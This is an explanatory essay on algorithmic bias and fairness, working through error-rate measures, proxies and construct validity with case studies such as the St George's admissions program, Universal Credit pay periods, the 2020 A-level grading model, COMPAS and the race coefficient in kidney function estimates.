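# Algorithmic bias and the limits of ethical consensus when norms are written into code

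## What algorithmic bias and discrimination mean

Algorithmic bias is a pattern in which a computer system treats some groups of people worse than others, by making less accurate predictions or harsher decisions about them. Banks, employers, hospitals, courts and welfare offices use computer systems to score, rank and select people. Academic work on algorithmic bias took shape in the 1990s, as Abeba Birhane recounts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (2026). The public took notice in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that estimates whether American defendants will reoffend, was biased against black people.

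Hardly anyone defends discriminatory results, and the people who build these systems often start from widely supported standards, such as ignoring race, serving the neediest first, and applying the same rules to everyone. An ethical consensus is this kind of agreement on a moral standard as people state it in words, before anyone specifies how to measure it. A system can follow the agreed standard and still disadvantage a group.

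### Written rules and learned models

Suppose a city welfare office receives 100 applications for a benefit and has enough staff to check only some of them closely. A few contain mistakes that would lead to overpayment. In the older kind of program, a person writes the rule for choosing which ones to check, such as checking everyone who has moved house twice in a year, and anybody can read that rule and argue with it.

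In a learned model, the rule comes from data rather than from a person. The office collects records of past applications as training data. Each record holds features, which are measurable facts such as age, household size and number of moves, and a target, which is the quantity the office wants to predict. Here the target is whether a full check found a wrong claim. A learning algorithm searches for the combination of features that best reproduces the target across the past cases. The result is a model, a formula that turns a new applicant's features into a score, say between 0 and 1. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, explain that developers usually fit the model on one part of the data and test it on another part that they held back. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, call the learning algorithm the "trainer" and the finished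 formula the "screener", and think people too often conflate the two.

The office turns scores into decisions by setting a threshold, say 0.6, and investigating everyone above it. Ideally, a score of 0.7 means that seven in ten applicants with that score have made a wrong claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that such a score may be accurate across many people even though a particular person never does what it predicts. A model is calibrated if a given score carries the same probability in every group.

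### Counting the errors

Say that 50 of the applicants are women and 50 are men, and that after the model has scored them the office, for once, checks all 100 files. The counts might come out like this (the numbers are invented):

| | All | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong claims | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Flagged by the model | 24 | 14 | 10 |
| Flagged, claim wrong | 12 | 6 | 6 |
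| Flagged, claim correct | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Selection rate | 24% | 28% | 20% |
| Base rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 20% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 43% | 60% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the decision. Here the decision is an investigation, and 14 of 50 women are investigated. The base rate is the share of the group that has the outcome, whatever the model predicted.

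The remaining measures have different denominators. The false positive rate is the share of people with correct claims whom the model flagged (8 of 40 women, 4 of 40 men). The false negative rate is the share of people with wrong claims whom the model missed (4 of 10 in both groups). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who had made a wrong claim (6 of 14 women, 6 of 10 men). The denominators are easy to mix up. The Stanford entry divides the false positives by everyone flagged, which gives the false discovery rate (57% for the women) rather than the false positive rate.

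In this office, women with correct claims are twice as likely to be investigated as men with correct claims, although women and men make wrong claims equally often. An official who looked only at the false negative rate would find no problem. Lowering the threshold would catch more wrong claims but also lead to more investigations of people whose claims were correct. When base rates differ between groups, several of these measures cannot all be equal across groups unless the model is perfect.

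Real offices seldom have such a table, because they learn the truth only about the people they investigate. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. It also affects hiring, where an employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed.

### Statistical error and moral wrong

"Bias" has a technical meaning and a moral one, and switching between them causes much confusion. Fazelpour and Danks define bias neutrally, as systematic deviation from a norm or standard. The bias is statistical when the standard is a stated quantity, such as the true average in a population, and moral when the standard is a moral principle.

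Statistical bias is systematic error, and it can be harmless. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2022) imagines a survey whose sign-up sheet hangs near the top of a notice board. Tall people sign up, so the sample's average height is well above the population's, but this wrongs nobody.

A bank's model may predict repayment accurately from income and wealth. Black Americans have less of both on average, at least partly because of past discrimination, so the model makes no statistical error when it scores them lower. Yet a bank that acts on those scores carries the old injustice into a new area of life, which the philosopher Deborah Hellman calls compounding injustice. The Stanford entry reports her view that this gives the bank a moral reason not to lend that way, though other reasons can outweigh it. People can dispute how strong that reason is, but better data would not remove it, because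 the data were already accurate.

The standard chosen for judging bias can itself favour one party. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions in the field treat bias as a departure from profit maximisation, and so build in the decision-maker's interests. A lender that made every profitable loan and no others would count as unbiased under such a definition, whoever benefited. Kasy prefers to measure how automated decisions affect people's welfare, both within and between groups.

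### Direct and indirect discrimination

Discrimination is a narrower idea than bias. It concerns protected characteristics, such as race, sex, age or disability. The law forbids certain kinds of unequal treatment based on these traits, which were chosen for historical reasons. According to *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, race and gender have been organising principles of whole societies, limiting people's access to work, education, credit and housing all at once. A single employer's dislike of an arbitrary trait does not cause comparable damage.

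Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. The welfare office would clearly be doing this if it added 0.1 to every woman's score. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact in American law, means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification.

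Stinson describes the unequal effects of a seemingly neutral rule, alphabetical order. In the 2020–21 school year, Toronto-area school boards used it to assign pupils to online classes, and then could not hire teachers fast enough. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, the overwhelming majority of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons to start. The initial letter had acted as a proxy for ethnicity, meaning a measurable variable that stands in for another. (In the 2000 US census, 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, against 0.75% of white people.) Stinson once supervised a university exam in which the same rule had filled a room almost entirely with Asian students, but this disadvantaged nobody because the room had the same lighting and desks as the others.

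A gap between groups therefore does not settle whether an algorithm discriminates. Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Bias and Discrimination in AI* that a hiring algorithm that favours the young discriminates only if the job gives no good reason to prefer them. The ratio of younger to older recruits cannot show whether such a reason exists. In the welfare example, the gap between selection rates of 28% and 20% is a reason to ask the office to justify it.

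### Three origins of bias

Later writers most often build on the classification in "Bias in Computer Systems" (1996), by Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Friedman and Nissenbaum used "bias" only in its moral sense, calling a system biased if it disadvantages certain people both systematically and unfairly. A random glitch does not count, and neither does a consistent error that harms no one. They sorted cases of bias by origin. *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems*, a workshop report from the same year by Friedman, Brok and colleagues, gives examples.

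Pre-existing bias comes from society, or from the individuals who shape the design, and usually exists before the system does. One study found that software designers sometimes unknowingly made programs that suited males better than females. Technical bias comes from the design itself, including hardware limits and attempts to turn qualities into numbers. The workshop's example was a computerised voting card with lengthy written instructions, on which less educated voters more often spoiled their ballots. Emergent bias appears only in use, typically when the users differ from those the designers had in mind. For example, American educational games that reward competition put pupils from more cooperative cultures at a disadvantage.

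The categories are still useful as a checklist. Simon, Wong and Rieder (2020), in *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*, report the criticism that machine learning research has concentrated on pre-existing bias and neglected technical and emergent bias. The categories are less reliable for classifying individual cases. Street Bump, a phone app that automatically reported potholes so that a city could direct its repairs, favoured wealthier districts because more people there owned smartphones. Stinson cannot decide whether that bias was pre-existing (unequal wealth), technical (dependence on certain phones) or emergent (a mismatch between expected and actual users), and a case can be made for each.

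### Can an algorithm itself be biased?

In June 2020, Twitter users shared an image in which a tool for sharpening blurred photographs had turned a fuzzy but recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a white man with blue eyes. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that such systems "are biased when data is biased" and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. LeCun and Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team at the time, then had an acrimonious exchange.

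People disagree about whether algorithms can be biased partly because they use the word "algorithm" differently. It can mean bare mathematics, which nobody can sensibly call biased, or an entire automated system used by a police force, which could plainly be biased. Stinson suggests a meaning between these two, the one computer scientists mostly use: a set of rules for carrying out a specific task. Alphabetical order, for example, has no bias in the abstract, but it can be biased when used as a rule for allocating scarce teachers.

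Kleinberg and colleagues give the best argument for blaming people and data. Once designers choose the outcome to predict, the available features and the training procedure, including its data, those choices determine the screening algorithm. Any discrimination in its decisions must therefore come from one of those choices, and the paper's appendix shows formally how to divide the total among them. Unlike a human manager, the algorithm has no hidden motive. Kleinberg and colleagues add that a person given the same skewed records would form the same mistaken impressions.

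The argument is sound, but it does not support LeCun's narrower claim, because the list includes the training procedure as well as the data. Biased data also do not always produce a model with the same bias. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a manager who feels threatened by able women and hires only those who interview badly; a model trained on his recruits will underrate women. *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) describes the opposite case. A manager who holds black applicants to a higher standard hires only the strongest of them. They do well in the job, so a model trained on their records rates black applicants more favourably than it would have if the manager had been fair.

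Changing the algorithm while keeping the data fixed can show that algorithms matter in their own right. Stinson reports a demonstration by Ghadiri and colleagues using k-means, a standard procedure that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters by minimising the total distance from points to cluster centres. When the data contain a large, spread-out group and a small group some way off, k-means with two clusters places both centres inside the large group, because this reduces the total distance most. The small group is left as outliers. With a slightly different objective, the same data yield one centre for each group.

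Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, measure the model's own contribution. They first train a separate model for each of two groups and record the gap between the groups' expected errors, which reflects how much harder one group is to predict. Then they train a single model on everybody and record the gap again. Writing $R_s$ for the expected squared error on group $s$, $\hat f_s$ for that group's separate model and $\hat f$ for the joint one, they compute

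$$\text{ADD} = \frac{|\mathbb{E}R_2(\hat f) - \mathbb{E}R_1(\hat f)|}{|\mathbb{E}R_2(\hat f_2) - \mathbb{E}R_1(\hat f_1)|}$$

A value above 1 means that the joint model has widened the gap. This can happen even when the groups are the same size and the data contain no misleading correlations. How much the gap widens depends on the number of parameters, the length of training and the penalty that developers put on large weights. The theory covers simple linear models, and the experiments use synthetic or partly synthetic data, so this work shows that the effect exists but not how large it is in a welfare office or a bank.

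Kleinberg and colleagues could correctly answer that somebody chose the penalty. Stinson addresses this by distinguishing where a bias is located from who is responsible for it. A bias can be in the training objective while the engineers who chose that objective, or the managers who never asked about it, are responsible.

Where bias enters a system still matters for detecting and repairing it. Kleinberg and colleagues propose that an outside auditor rerun the training to see whether it produces a markedly more accurate model, which would expose a firm that had deliberately trained its model badly. But *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) found, on many datasets, that models trained on different small samples of the same data varied far more in the gap between groups' selection rates than in accuracy. A firm could therefore keep the model with the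 widest gap and still pass the audit. Repairing the data also has limits. In Toronto, it would have meant giving children new surnames. *Bias in the Machine* summarises an argument by the machine learning researcher Sara Hooker that, even where a repair is possible, developers must know in advance which sensitive attributes are behind the harm and have complete, reliable labels for them, and that they rarely have either.

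## How a norm becomes code and where assumptions enter

Before anyone can collect data or train a model, somebody has to turn the agreed norm into instructions a computer can run. In the welfare office example, suppose the city council has resolved that investigators should concentrate on the claims most likely to be wrong. The people who build the system must then make six choices, each of which rests on an assumption the council never voted on.

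| Step | The office's choice | What the choice assumes |
|---|---|---|
| State the norm | Check the claims most likely to be wrong | Honest mistakes and fraud belong together |
| Choose a measurable stand-in | An investigator recorded an overpayment | Investigators' records are correct |
| Choose the cases or data | Files from the past three years | The people investigated then resemble the people applying now |
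| Fix the rule or objective | Make as few wrong predictions as possible | Missing a wrong claim is exactly as bad as flagging a correct one |
| Set the threshold | Investigate every score above 0.6 | At the margin, finding six wrong claims is worth four needless investigations |
| Attach an action | Stop payments during the investigation | People with correct claims can manage without the money |

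Writing an objective into an algorithm can change a practice even when people were already pursuing that objective. Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, give the example of a trader planning a delivery round. When she plans by hand, she aims for a short route but never finds the shortest, which leaves the driver some slack to adapt the day a little. An algorithm with the same aim removes that slack. Analysts routinely minimise distance or time, but much more rarely ask where the driver would like to stop for lunch.

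### Construct validity

Social scientists call the second step operationalisation, which means replacing a concept such as need or merit with something a computer can measure. Such a concept is a construct, which people can't observe directly and must infer from things they can. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that many of the harms described in the literature on unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalisation. Computer scientists tend to miss this mismatch because they treat the two as the same.

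Even height shows the difficulty. If $h$ is a person's true height and $\hat h_n$ the $n$th measurement of it, then

$$\hat h_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

where $\epsilon_n$ is the error. When the errors are random and centred on zero, averaging many measurements gets rid of them. But on dating websites men exaggerate their height more often than women do, and by more. Averaging a million profiles would leave that error in place, and it would still differ by sex.

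Jacobs and Wallach say a measure should be reliable, meaning that it gives similar answers when the thing measured has not changed. Many American school districts rated teachers with models based on changes in their pupils' test scores. One such model gave Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is unlikely to have improved that much.

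Construct validity is about whether a measure captures the construct at all. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects. A measure has face validity if its results look plausible, and content validity if it covers everything that belongs to the construct and nothing else. It has convergent validity if it agrees with measures researchers already have reason to trust, and discriminant validity if it does not accidentally track another construct. It has predictive validity if it predicts related facts that were not used to produce it, and hypothesis validity if its results match what researchers have good reason to expect about the construct. Consequential validity concerns what happens once people act on the measure.

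The teacher ratings did badly on several of these. Test scores measure only part of good teaching. Sarah Wysocki received a low rating despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. Schools responded to the ratings by teaching to the test. Developers can use the framework to see where to look for problems, but it doesn't give a pass or a fail, because validity is a matter of degree and people have to argue for it. For instance, using the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need raises a problem of content validity before anybody trains a model, because cost also depends on access to care. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to language models used as judges.

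Jacobs and Wallach add a warning about convergent validity. Agreement with an older measure is reassuring only if somebody has validated the older measure.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to do the first screening of applications. Assessors were rejecting about three-quarters of applicants based on their written applications alone. Few people would object to Franglen's aims. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he mainly wanted to save time, but he also hoped to remove inconsistencies by evaluating every applicant the same way.

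Franglen needed a measure of an applicant's suitability, and he used the grade that the school's selectors would have given. According to the official inquiry, quoted in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025), he observed the selectors' decisions over a number of years and adjusted the program to match. In 1979 the program and the human assessors both graded that year's applicants, and they agreed 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

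The school's administrators took the agreement as proof that the program could replace the selectors. This was the kind of evidence of convergent validity that Jacobs and Wallach warn about, because nobody had checked the selectors. The selectors had been marking down women and people with foreign names, and Franglen reproduced this in the program's weights. The national application form did not record race, so the program had to infer it from surname and place of birth. Applicants could lose 15 points for a non-European name, and women lost three on average for their sex.

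Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, saw the effect by chance in November 1986, when he walked past an office where an administrator was entering applications. Collier (2020) recounts in *a racist episode a necessary reminder* that he asked the administrator to enter one applicant as male and Caucasian, and the score was 19. When the same applicant was entered as female and non-Caucasian, the score was 37. Lower scores were better, so the first version would have got an interview and the second a rejection. The 18-point difference is the sum of the penalties for being female and non-Caucasian.

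Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which published its findings on 25 February 1988. The Commission found that the school had discriminated in its admissions, and the school accepted the allegations as proven, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, *St. George's medical school*, 1988). According to Lowry and Macpherson's editorial *A blot on the profession* (1988), reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the school refused interviews to as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year purely because of their sex or racial origin. The school later offered places to three people it had turned down.

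According to the Commission, the program "replicated the discrimination that was already being practised by the selectors". St George's even had a better record than most London medical schools, and 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster. But Franglen's wish for consistency may have done some harm, because after 1982 an applicant with a foreign name had no chance of meeting a first-stage selector who did not care about names, as might have happened before.

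### Universal Credit

Universal Credit, a British benefit for people on low incomes, shrinks as a claimant's earnings rise. To apply that principle, the Department for Work and Pensions needed to know what each claimant earned in a month. Its regulations created an assessment period of one month, starting from the date of the claim, and counted any pay that arrived within it as earnings. Employers report wages to the tax authority as they pay them, so a computer can do the calculation without an official. The department chose a month because around 75% of employees received their wages monthly.

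This works if each period contains one payday. Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady on £472 a month, applied on 31 August 2017, so her periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next. Her employer paid her on the last working day of each month. Whenever a month ended on a weekend or bank holiday, her pay came early and fell into the previous period. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), somebody with these dates would have had two salaries in three of the twelve periods in 2018 and none in four.

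The swings left Johnson worse off overall. Claimants with children can earn up to a set amount, the work allowance, before their benefit falls. They then lose 63p of benefit for each further pound they earn. With the 2018 allowance of £192, Johnson's £472 wage reduced her benefit by 0.63 × (472 − 192) = £176.40 in an ordinary month, or £352.80 over two. When both salaries landed in one period, the reduction was 0.63 × (944 − 192) = £473.76 in that period and zero in the next. She therefore lost an extra £120.96, which she never got back. Four such shifts come to £484, close to the £500 a year that she told the court she was losing.

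According to Meers in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, about 85,000 people were in a similar position. Meers gives the annual loss as £1,168 at 2020 rates, but that is the total of four lost allowances. At 63p in the pound, the lost benefit would be about £736.

A reliability test would have caught the fault. Jacobs and Wallach, who knew of the problem from a Human Rights Watch report, point out that the developers could have entered the same wages with different start dates and compared the results. The regulations wrongly treated money received between two arbitrary dates as a month's earnings, although they measured the amount received to the penny.

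Johnson and three other working mothers took the government to court. The lower court ruled in their favour because the regulation required earnings to be "based on" the amounts received, which the court took to allow adjustment. The Court of Appeal rejected that reading, partly because Parliament had intended a computer to do the calculation, and a computer could not judge which month each payment belonged to.

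The mothers still won. The government conceded that the effect on them was arbitrary and served no policy, but argued that a complex system needs clear lines. It said that a fix would cost at least about £7.35 million and that its engineers would have to rebuild the calculator from scratch. Lady Justice Rose did not accept that the engineers could not program the computer to recognise the clash of dates, and the court held that refusing to make an exception was irrational, a standard that claimants very rarely meet. Meers notes that officials had assured the minister that the computer might be programmed to spot unexpected swings in income, but nobody did this. Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions* records that in October 2020 the government laid new regulations that let it move a payment into a different period.

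The people who lost money shared only an unlucky pair of dates, which is not a protected characteristic. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe similar groups, such as Dutch drivers who paid more for car insurance because their flat number contained a letter.

### The 2020 A-level grades

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, England cancelled its A-level exams, which largely decide university places. Ofqual, the exam regulator, had to produce grades without exams and keep those grades comparable with earlier years. It asked teachers for the grade each pupil would probably have achieved and a ranking of the pupils in each subject. The teachers' grades were generous and would have given an A or A* to about 38% of entries, compared with about 25% in 2019.

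Ofqual therefore predicted how many pupils at each school should get each grade, and handed the grades out in order of rank. Its technical report, published with the results that August, gives a formula for the share of pupils at a school who should get a particular grade. It simplifies to

$$P = C + r\,(q - p)$$

Here $C$ is the share who got that grade at the school in recent years, and $q$ and $p$ are the shares that national data would predict from the earlier exam results of this year's pupils and of their predecessors, respectively. The fraction of this year's pupils whose earlier results Ofqual could match is $r$. The formula assumes that a school's pupils will do as well as its previous ones, after adjusting for differences in their earlier results.

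Suppose nobody at a school has had an A* in chemistry for three years, and this year's 20 pupils have slightly better earlier results, so $q - p$ is two percentage points. With $r = 1$, the formula predicts 0.4 of an A* for the whole class. An outstanding pupil at the top of the ranking would probably miss the grade, however highly her teacher rated her.

The formula was useless for small classes, because three past results do little to predict the next three. Where a school had five or fewer entries in a subject (measured as the harmonic mean of present and past numbers), Ofqual therefore gave pupils their teachers' grades. Between five and 15 entries, it blended the teachers' grades with the model's. Above 15, it used the teachers' ranking of pupils but not their grades.

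This was statistically reasonable, but private schools teach more small classes than state schools do, so more of their pupils kept the generous grades. Ofqual lowered about 39% of teachers' grades overall. The share of entries awarded an A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points on the previous year at private schools and by 2.0 points at state comprehensives, although the formula did not include school type. Stinson describes days of angry protest at what students saw as class discrimination. Within a week, the government abandoned the model and gave pupils their teachers' grades where these were higher.

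Pupils and Ofqual also disagreed about what a grade is for. Ofqual had promised comparable standards and came close to delivering them nationally. Pupils want grades that reflect their own work, and a model that reproduces their school's past results cannot provide them.

### Three spaces and two assumptions

All three systems recorded information about people and used it to make decisions. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes this process with three "spaces". The construct space holds people's true characteristics that matter for the decision, the observed space holds what an institution can record about them, and the decision space holds the outcomes. For example, a college that values perseverance cannot observe it directly, so it uses a survey score to decide which applicants to admit.

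In each space, people lie closer together or further apart depending on how similar they are. Friedler and colleagues measure how badly a step distorts the picture by the largest change it makes to the distance between any two people. If $f$ carries people from space $X$ to space $Y$, its distortion is the smallest number $\rho_f$ for which

$$|d_X(p,q) - d_Y(f(p),f(q))| \le \rho_f$$

holds for every pair $p$ and $q$. Nobody can calculate this for the step from the construct space to the observed space, because nobody can see the construct space. So anyone who calls a decision fair has to assume something about it.

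Friedler and colleagues find two mostly unstated assumptions in the literature. One, which they call "what you see is what you get", is that measurements show people more or less as they are. The other, "we're all equal", is that groups have nearly the same distribution of ability in the construct space, so a gap in the measurements comes from the measuring. Some people hold the second assumption as a factual belief, and others as a moral one. On the moral view, groups may differ by the age of 18, but only because of things like bad schools, which a college should not count against anybody.

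An invented example shows how the two conflict. A college has 60 places and 200 applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. On the entrance test, 40 applicants from group A and 20 from group B score 600 or more. At every rank, group B's score is 60 points lower than group A's. The college could admit everyone who scored at least 600, which means 40 from A and 20 from B, or it could admit the top 30 from each group, which puts the cut-off at 630 for A and 570 for B.

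If scores accurately measure applicants' ability, the single cut-off is fair. Admitting equal numbers from each group would be unfair because the college would reject an applicant from A with 620 and admit a weaker one from B with 580 only because of their groups.

If the groups are equally able, the test scores everyone in B 60 points too low. The applicant with 580 is then as able as somebody in A with 640. In this case the single cut-off discriminates against her, because the college rejects her and admits a less able applicant from A with 610.

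The scores are identical in both versions, so other evidence is needed to tell which is right. Friedler and colleagues cite research finding that verbal questions in the SAT, an American admissions test, worked differently for African-American candidates. That finding counts against taking those scores at face value, but it does not establish that the groups are equal. The truth may also lie between the two versions. If the test takes only 30 points off group B, the single cut-off admits too few of its members and the equal-numbers rule admits too many.

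Friedler and colleagues prove that each kind of rule does what its supporters want under its own assumption, with one exception. A yes-or-no decision can never treat all similar people similarly, even when the measurements are perfect, because an applicant with 599 will be rejected while one with 600 is admitted. Whoever writes the college's admissions rule has to choose one of the assumptions, perhaps without having heard of them.

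### Programmers as policymakers

The legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in "Technological Due Process" (2008) that programmers make policy when they translate rules into code. Written law is full of gaps and vague terms, which officials used to interpret case by case. A program needs an answer in advance, so someone, often a programmer, has to supply one that then applies to everybody, much as a new regulation would. American agencies normally have to announce a new regulation and let the public comment on it, but nobody does this for code. Citron's main example was Colorado's benefits system, into which programmers had written more than 900 incorrect rules.

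An incorrect rule is a mistake rather than a policy, but the effect on a claimant who loses her benefits is much the same. Bellenguez and colleagues make a related point about choices that are not mistakes. As organisations come to rely on algorithms, part of the responsibility moves from the person who makes the decision to the analyst who designed the tool. Each may assume that the other has dealt with a difficult question when neither has.

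Citron's argument fits St George's well, since one man set the weights for a whole school. It fits Universal Credit less well, because ministers chose the monthly assessment periods themselves and put them in published regulations. The software mattered mostly afterwards, as a reason for not changing the periods.

Her critics can reply that code at least makes the policy open to inspection, whereas a selection committee has no list of weights to inspect. IEEE Spectrum observes that discrimination was rampant in British universities in the 1980s, and that the Commission caught St George's only because the school had written its biases into a program. Collier could change two entries and see the score move from 19 to 37, an experiment he could not have run on a committee.

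Still, the program had been running for four years by then. A senior committee had reviewed it and seen nothing wrong, after Franglen assured its members that the weights came from past admissions and would make only a marginal difference. William Evans, the administrator whom Collier later found at the computer, had raised the alarm in 1984, and his manager told him to keep such matters confidential. When Collier asked the dean how the scores worked, the dean said Collier would not understand the program.

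Code can be inspected, but only by people with access to it and a reason to look. The company behind COMPAS, the American program for predicting reoffending, has never made its full formula readily available. Franglen's program was unusually easy to read because he had set the penalties himself. A learned model, by contrast, may contain no line that takes off points for a foreign name, and a language model's values are spread across billions of numbers. An inspector would have to change the inputs and see what happens, as Collier did.

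## Treating like cases alike, and why ignoring race or sex is not enough

The program at St George's took points off for being female and for having a foreign name, so the obvious repair would have been to delete those penalties and stop entering the information. An argument that most people would accept supports this repair:

1. Institutions should treat like cases alike.
2. Race and sex have no bearing on whether two cases are alike.
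3. A system that never receives a person's race or sex cannot treat anybody differently because of it.
4. A system that never receives race or sex therefore treats people fairly.

Computer scientists call this standard fairness through unawareness. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the rule that an algorithm is fair so long as it does not explicitly use any protected characteristic. An auditor can check this by reading the list of inputs, and the rule stops an office from adding 0.1 to every woman's score. But the premises have problems, and even if they were all true, a system that ignores protected characteristics could still be unfair on other grounds, as Universal Credit was to people whose paydays fell at unlucky times.

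### Harmless features that add up

A system can act on a characteristic it is never given, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a welfare office has 1,000 claimants from an ethnic minority and 1,000 from the majority, and wrong claims are equally common in both groups. In the past, inspectors trusted the minority less and investigated 40% of its members, compared with 20% of the majority. The office now trains a model, without data on ethnicity, to predict whom an inspector would have investigated.

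The model receives only three facts: whether the claimant lives east of the river, holds a vocational diploma and uses a prepaid phone. Each is true of 70% of the minority and 30% of the majority. Within each group, the three facts are statistically independent of one another and of the inspectors' choices.

| Facts true of the claimant | Minority | Majority | Minority share | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
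| All three | 343 | 27 | 93% | 39% |
| Two | 441 | 189 | 70% | 34% |
| One | 189 | 441 | 30% | 26% |
| None | 27 | 343 | 7% | 21% |

Each fact alone is a weak clue to ethnicity, but 93% of the people with all three belong to the minority. The scores follow the minority share because only ethnicity had influenced the inspectors.

If the office carries out 600 investigations, as the inspectors did, and starts with the highest scores, it will investigate all 370 people with three facts and 230 of the 630 people with two. On average, 504 of those investigated will be from the minority and 96 from the majority. The blind model thus raises the minority's investigation rate from 40% to 50% and lowers the majority's from 20% to 10%. The gap grows because the office investigates strictly in order of score, even though the scores differ only modestly.

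After race or sex is deleted from a dataset, other features can still contain the same information. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) calls this redundant encoding. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the examples of a name on a CV, which reveals gender by itself, and the entries in a browsing history, which reveal it in combination.

Something similar happened in the Netherlands, without any machine learning. Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch student finance agency DUO checked whether students who claimed a grant for living away from their parents actually did. It chose many of these students using a simple scoring rule based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) divided almost 215,000 students from 2014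 into three clusters with similar features. In one cluster, an estimated 41% of students had a non-European migration background, and the rule rated 50% as high risk. In the cluster with the fewest high-risk ratings, the figures were 10% and 3%. In 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

These figures show which students the rule singled out, but not how often it was wrong. The agency had established the truth only for the 3,179 students whose cases its staff had reviewed.

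Developers often try to solve the problem by removing proxies too, as Amsterdam did when it took sensitive features out of a welfare model. But in the invented office, no single feature is a strong proxy. If the office drops one of the three features, 84% of people with both of the others still belong to the minority. Removing a proxy can also remove relevant information. In the Dutch data, distance from the parents' home was a proxy for migration background, but it is plausibly related to whether a student is pretending to live elsewhere.

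### Women's risk scores and *State v. Loomis*

The premise that race and sex have no bearing on a case sounds purely moral, but it also makes a factual claim. Dwork and colleagues imagine a community that steers its most talented students into science and engineering and its less talented ones into finance, while everybody else does the reverse. A firm that looks for talent among economics students, and ignores which community they come from, will choose the wrong people from that community. Talent is equally common in both groups, but the same degree is evidence of different things. (Language models that refuse to distinguish between groups can go wrong in a similar way.)

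Predictions of reoffending raise the same problem for sex. Suppose that 1,000 defendants have identical criminal records. Of the 800 men, 400 are rearrested within two years (50%), and of the 200 women, 60 are (30%). A model that does not use sex will give them all the overall rate of 46%. If a court detains everyone who scores above 40%, it will detain all 200 women based on a score that overstates their risk by about half.

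Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel reported in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that women in Broward County, Florida, who scored seven out of ten on COMPAS reoffended about as often as men who scored five.

The version of COMPAS used in Wisconsin took sex into account. A judge who had seen Eric Loomis's COMPAS scores sentenced him to six years in prison. His lawyer, Rosenberg (2015), argued that relying on the tool violated Loomis's right to due process because it considered gender. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court ruled against him. Both sides agreed that men reoffend more often on average, according to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016), and the court concluded that considering sex made the tool more accurate. It added that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his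 sex, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) explains.

Accuracy is a good reason to include sex, but not a sufficient one. If it were, a court could also raise the scores of black defendants wherever police rearrested them more often, and few people would defend that. Anyone who accepts sex in the formula but rejects race needs a further reason. One possible reason is that racial gaps in arrests partly reflect where police patrol, so they are poor evidence of gaps in offending. Another is that raising black defendants' scores would compound an old injustice, in Hellman's sense.

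Loomis also had a point. In the invented example, adding sex to the model raises every man's score from 46% to 50% because of what other men have done. A defender of the tool can reply that all risk scores work like this. A young defendant's score is higher because of what other young people have done, and a tool that made no such comparisons could not predict anything.

### The race coefficient in kidney tests

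American doctors used a protected characteristic to make estimates of kidney function more accurate, and this delayed treatment for thousands of people. Doctors usually estimate kidney function with a formula that combines the patient's age and sex with their level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. The result is the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), in millilitres a minute adjusted for body size. A lower number means worse kidney function.

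From 2009, American laboratories widely used a formula that estimated kidney function from creatinine levels and multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Its developers had found that measured kidney function was higher on average in the Black participants in their studies than in others with the same creatinine level. Doctors often attributed the difference to greater muscle mass, but the evidence for this was weak.

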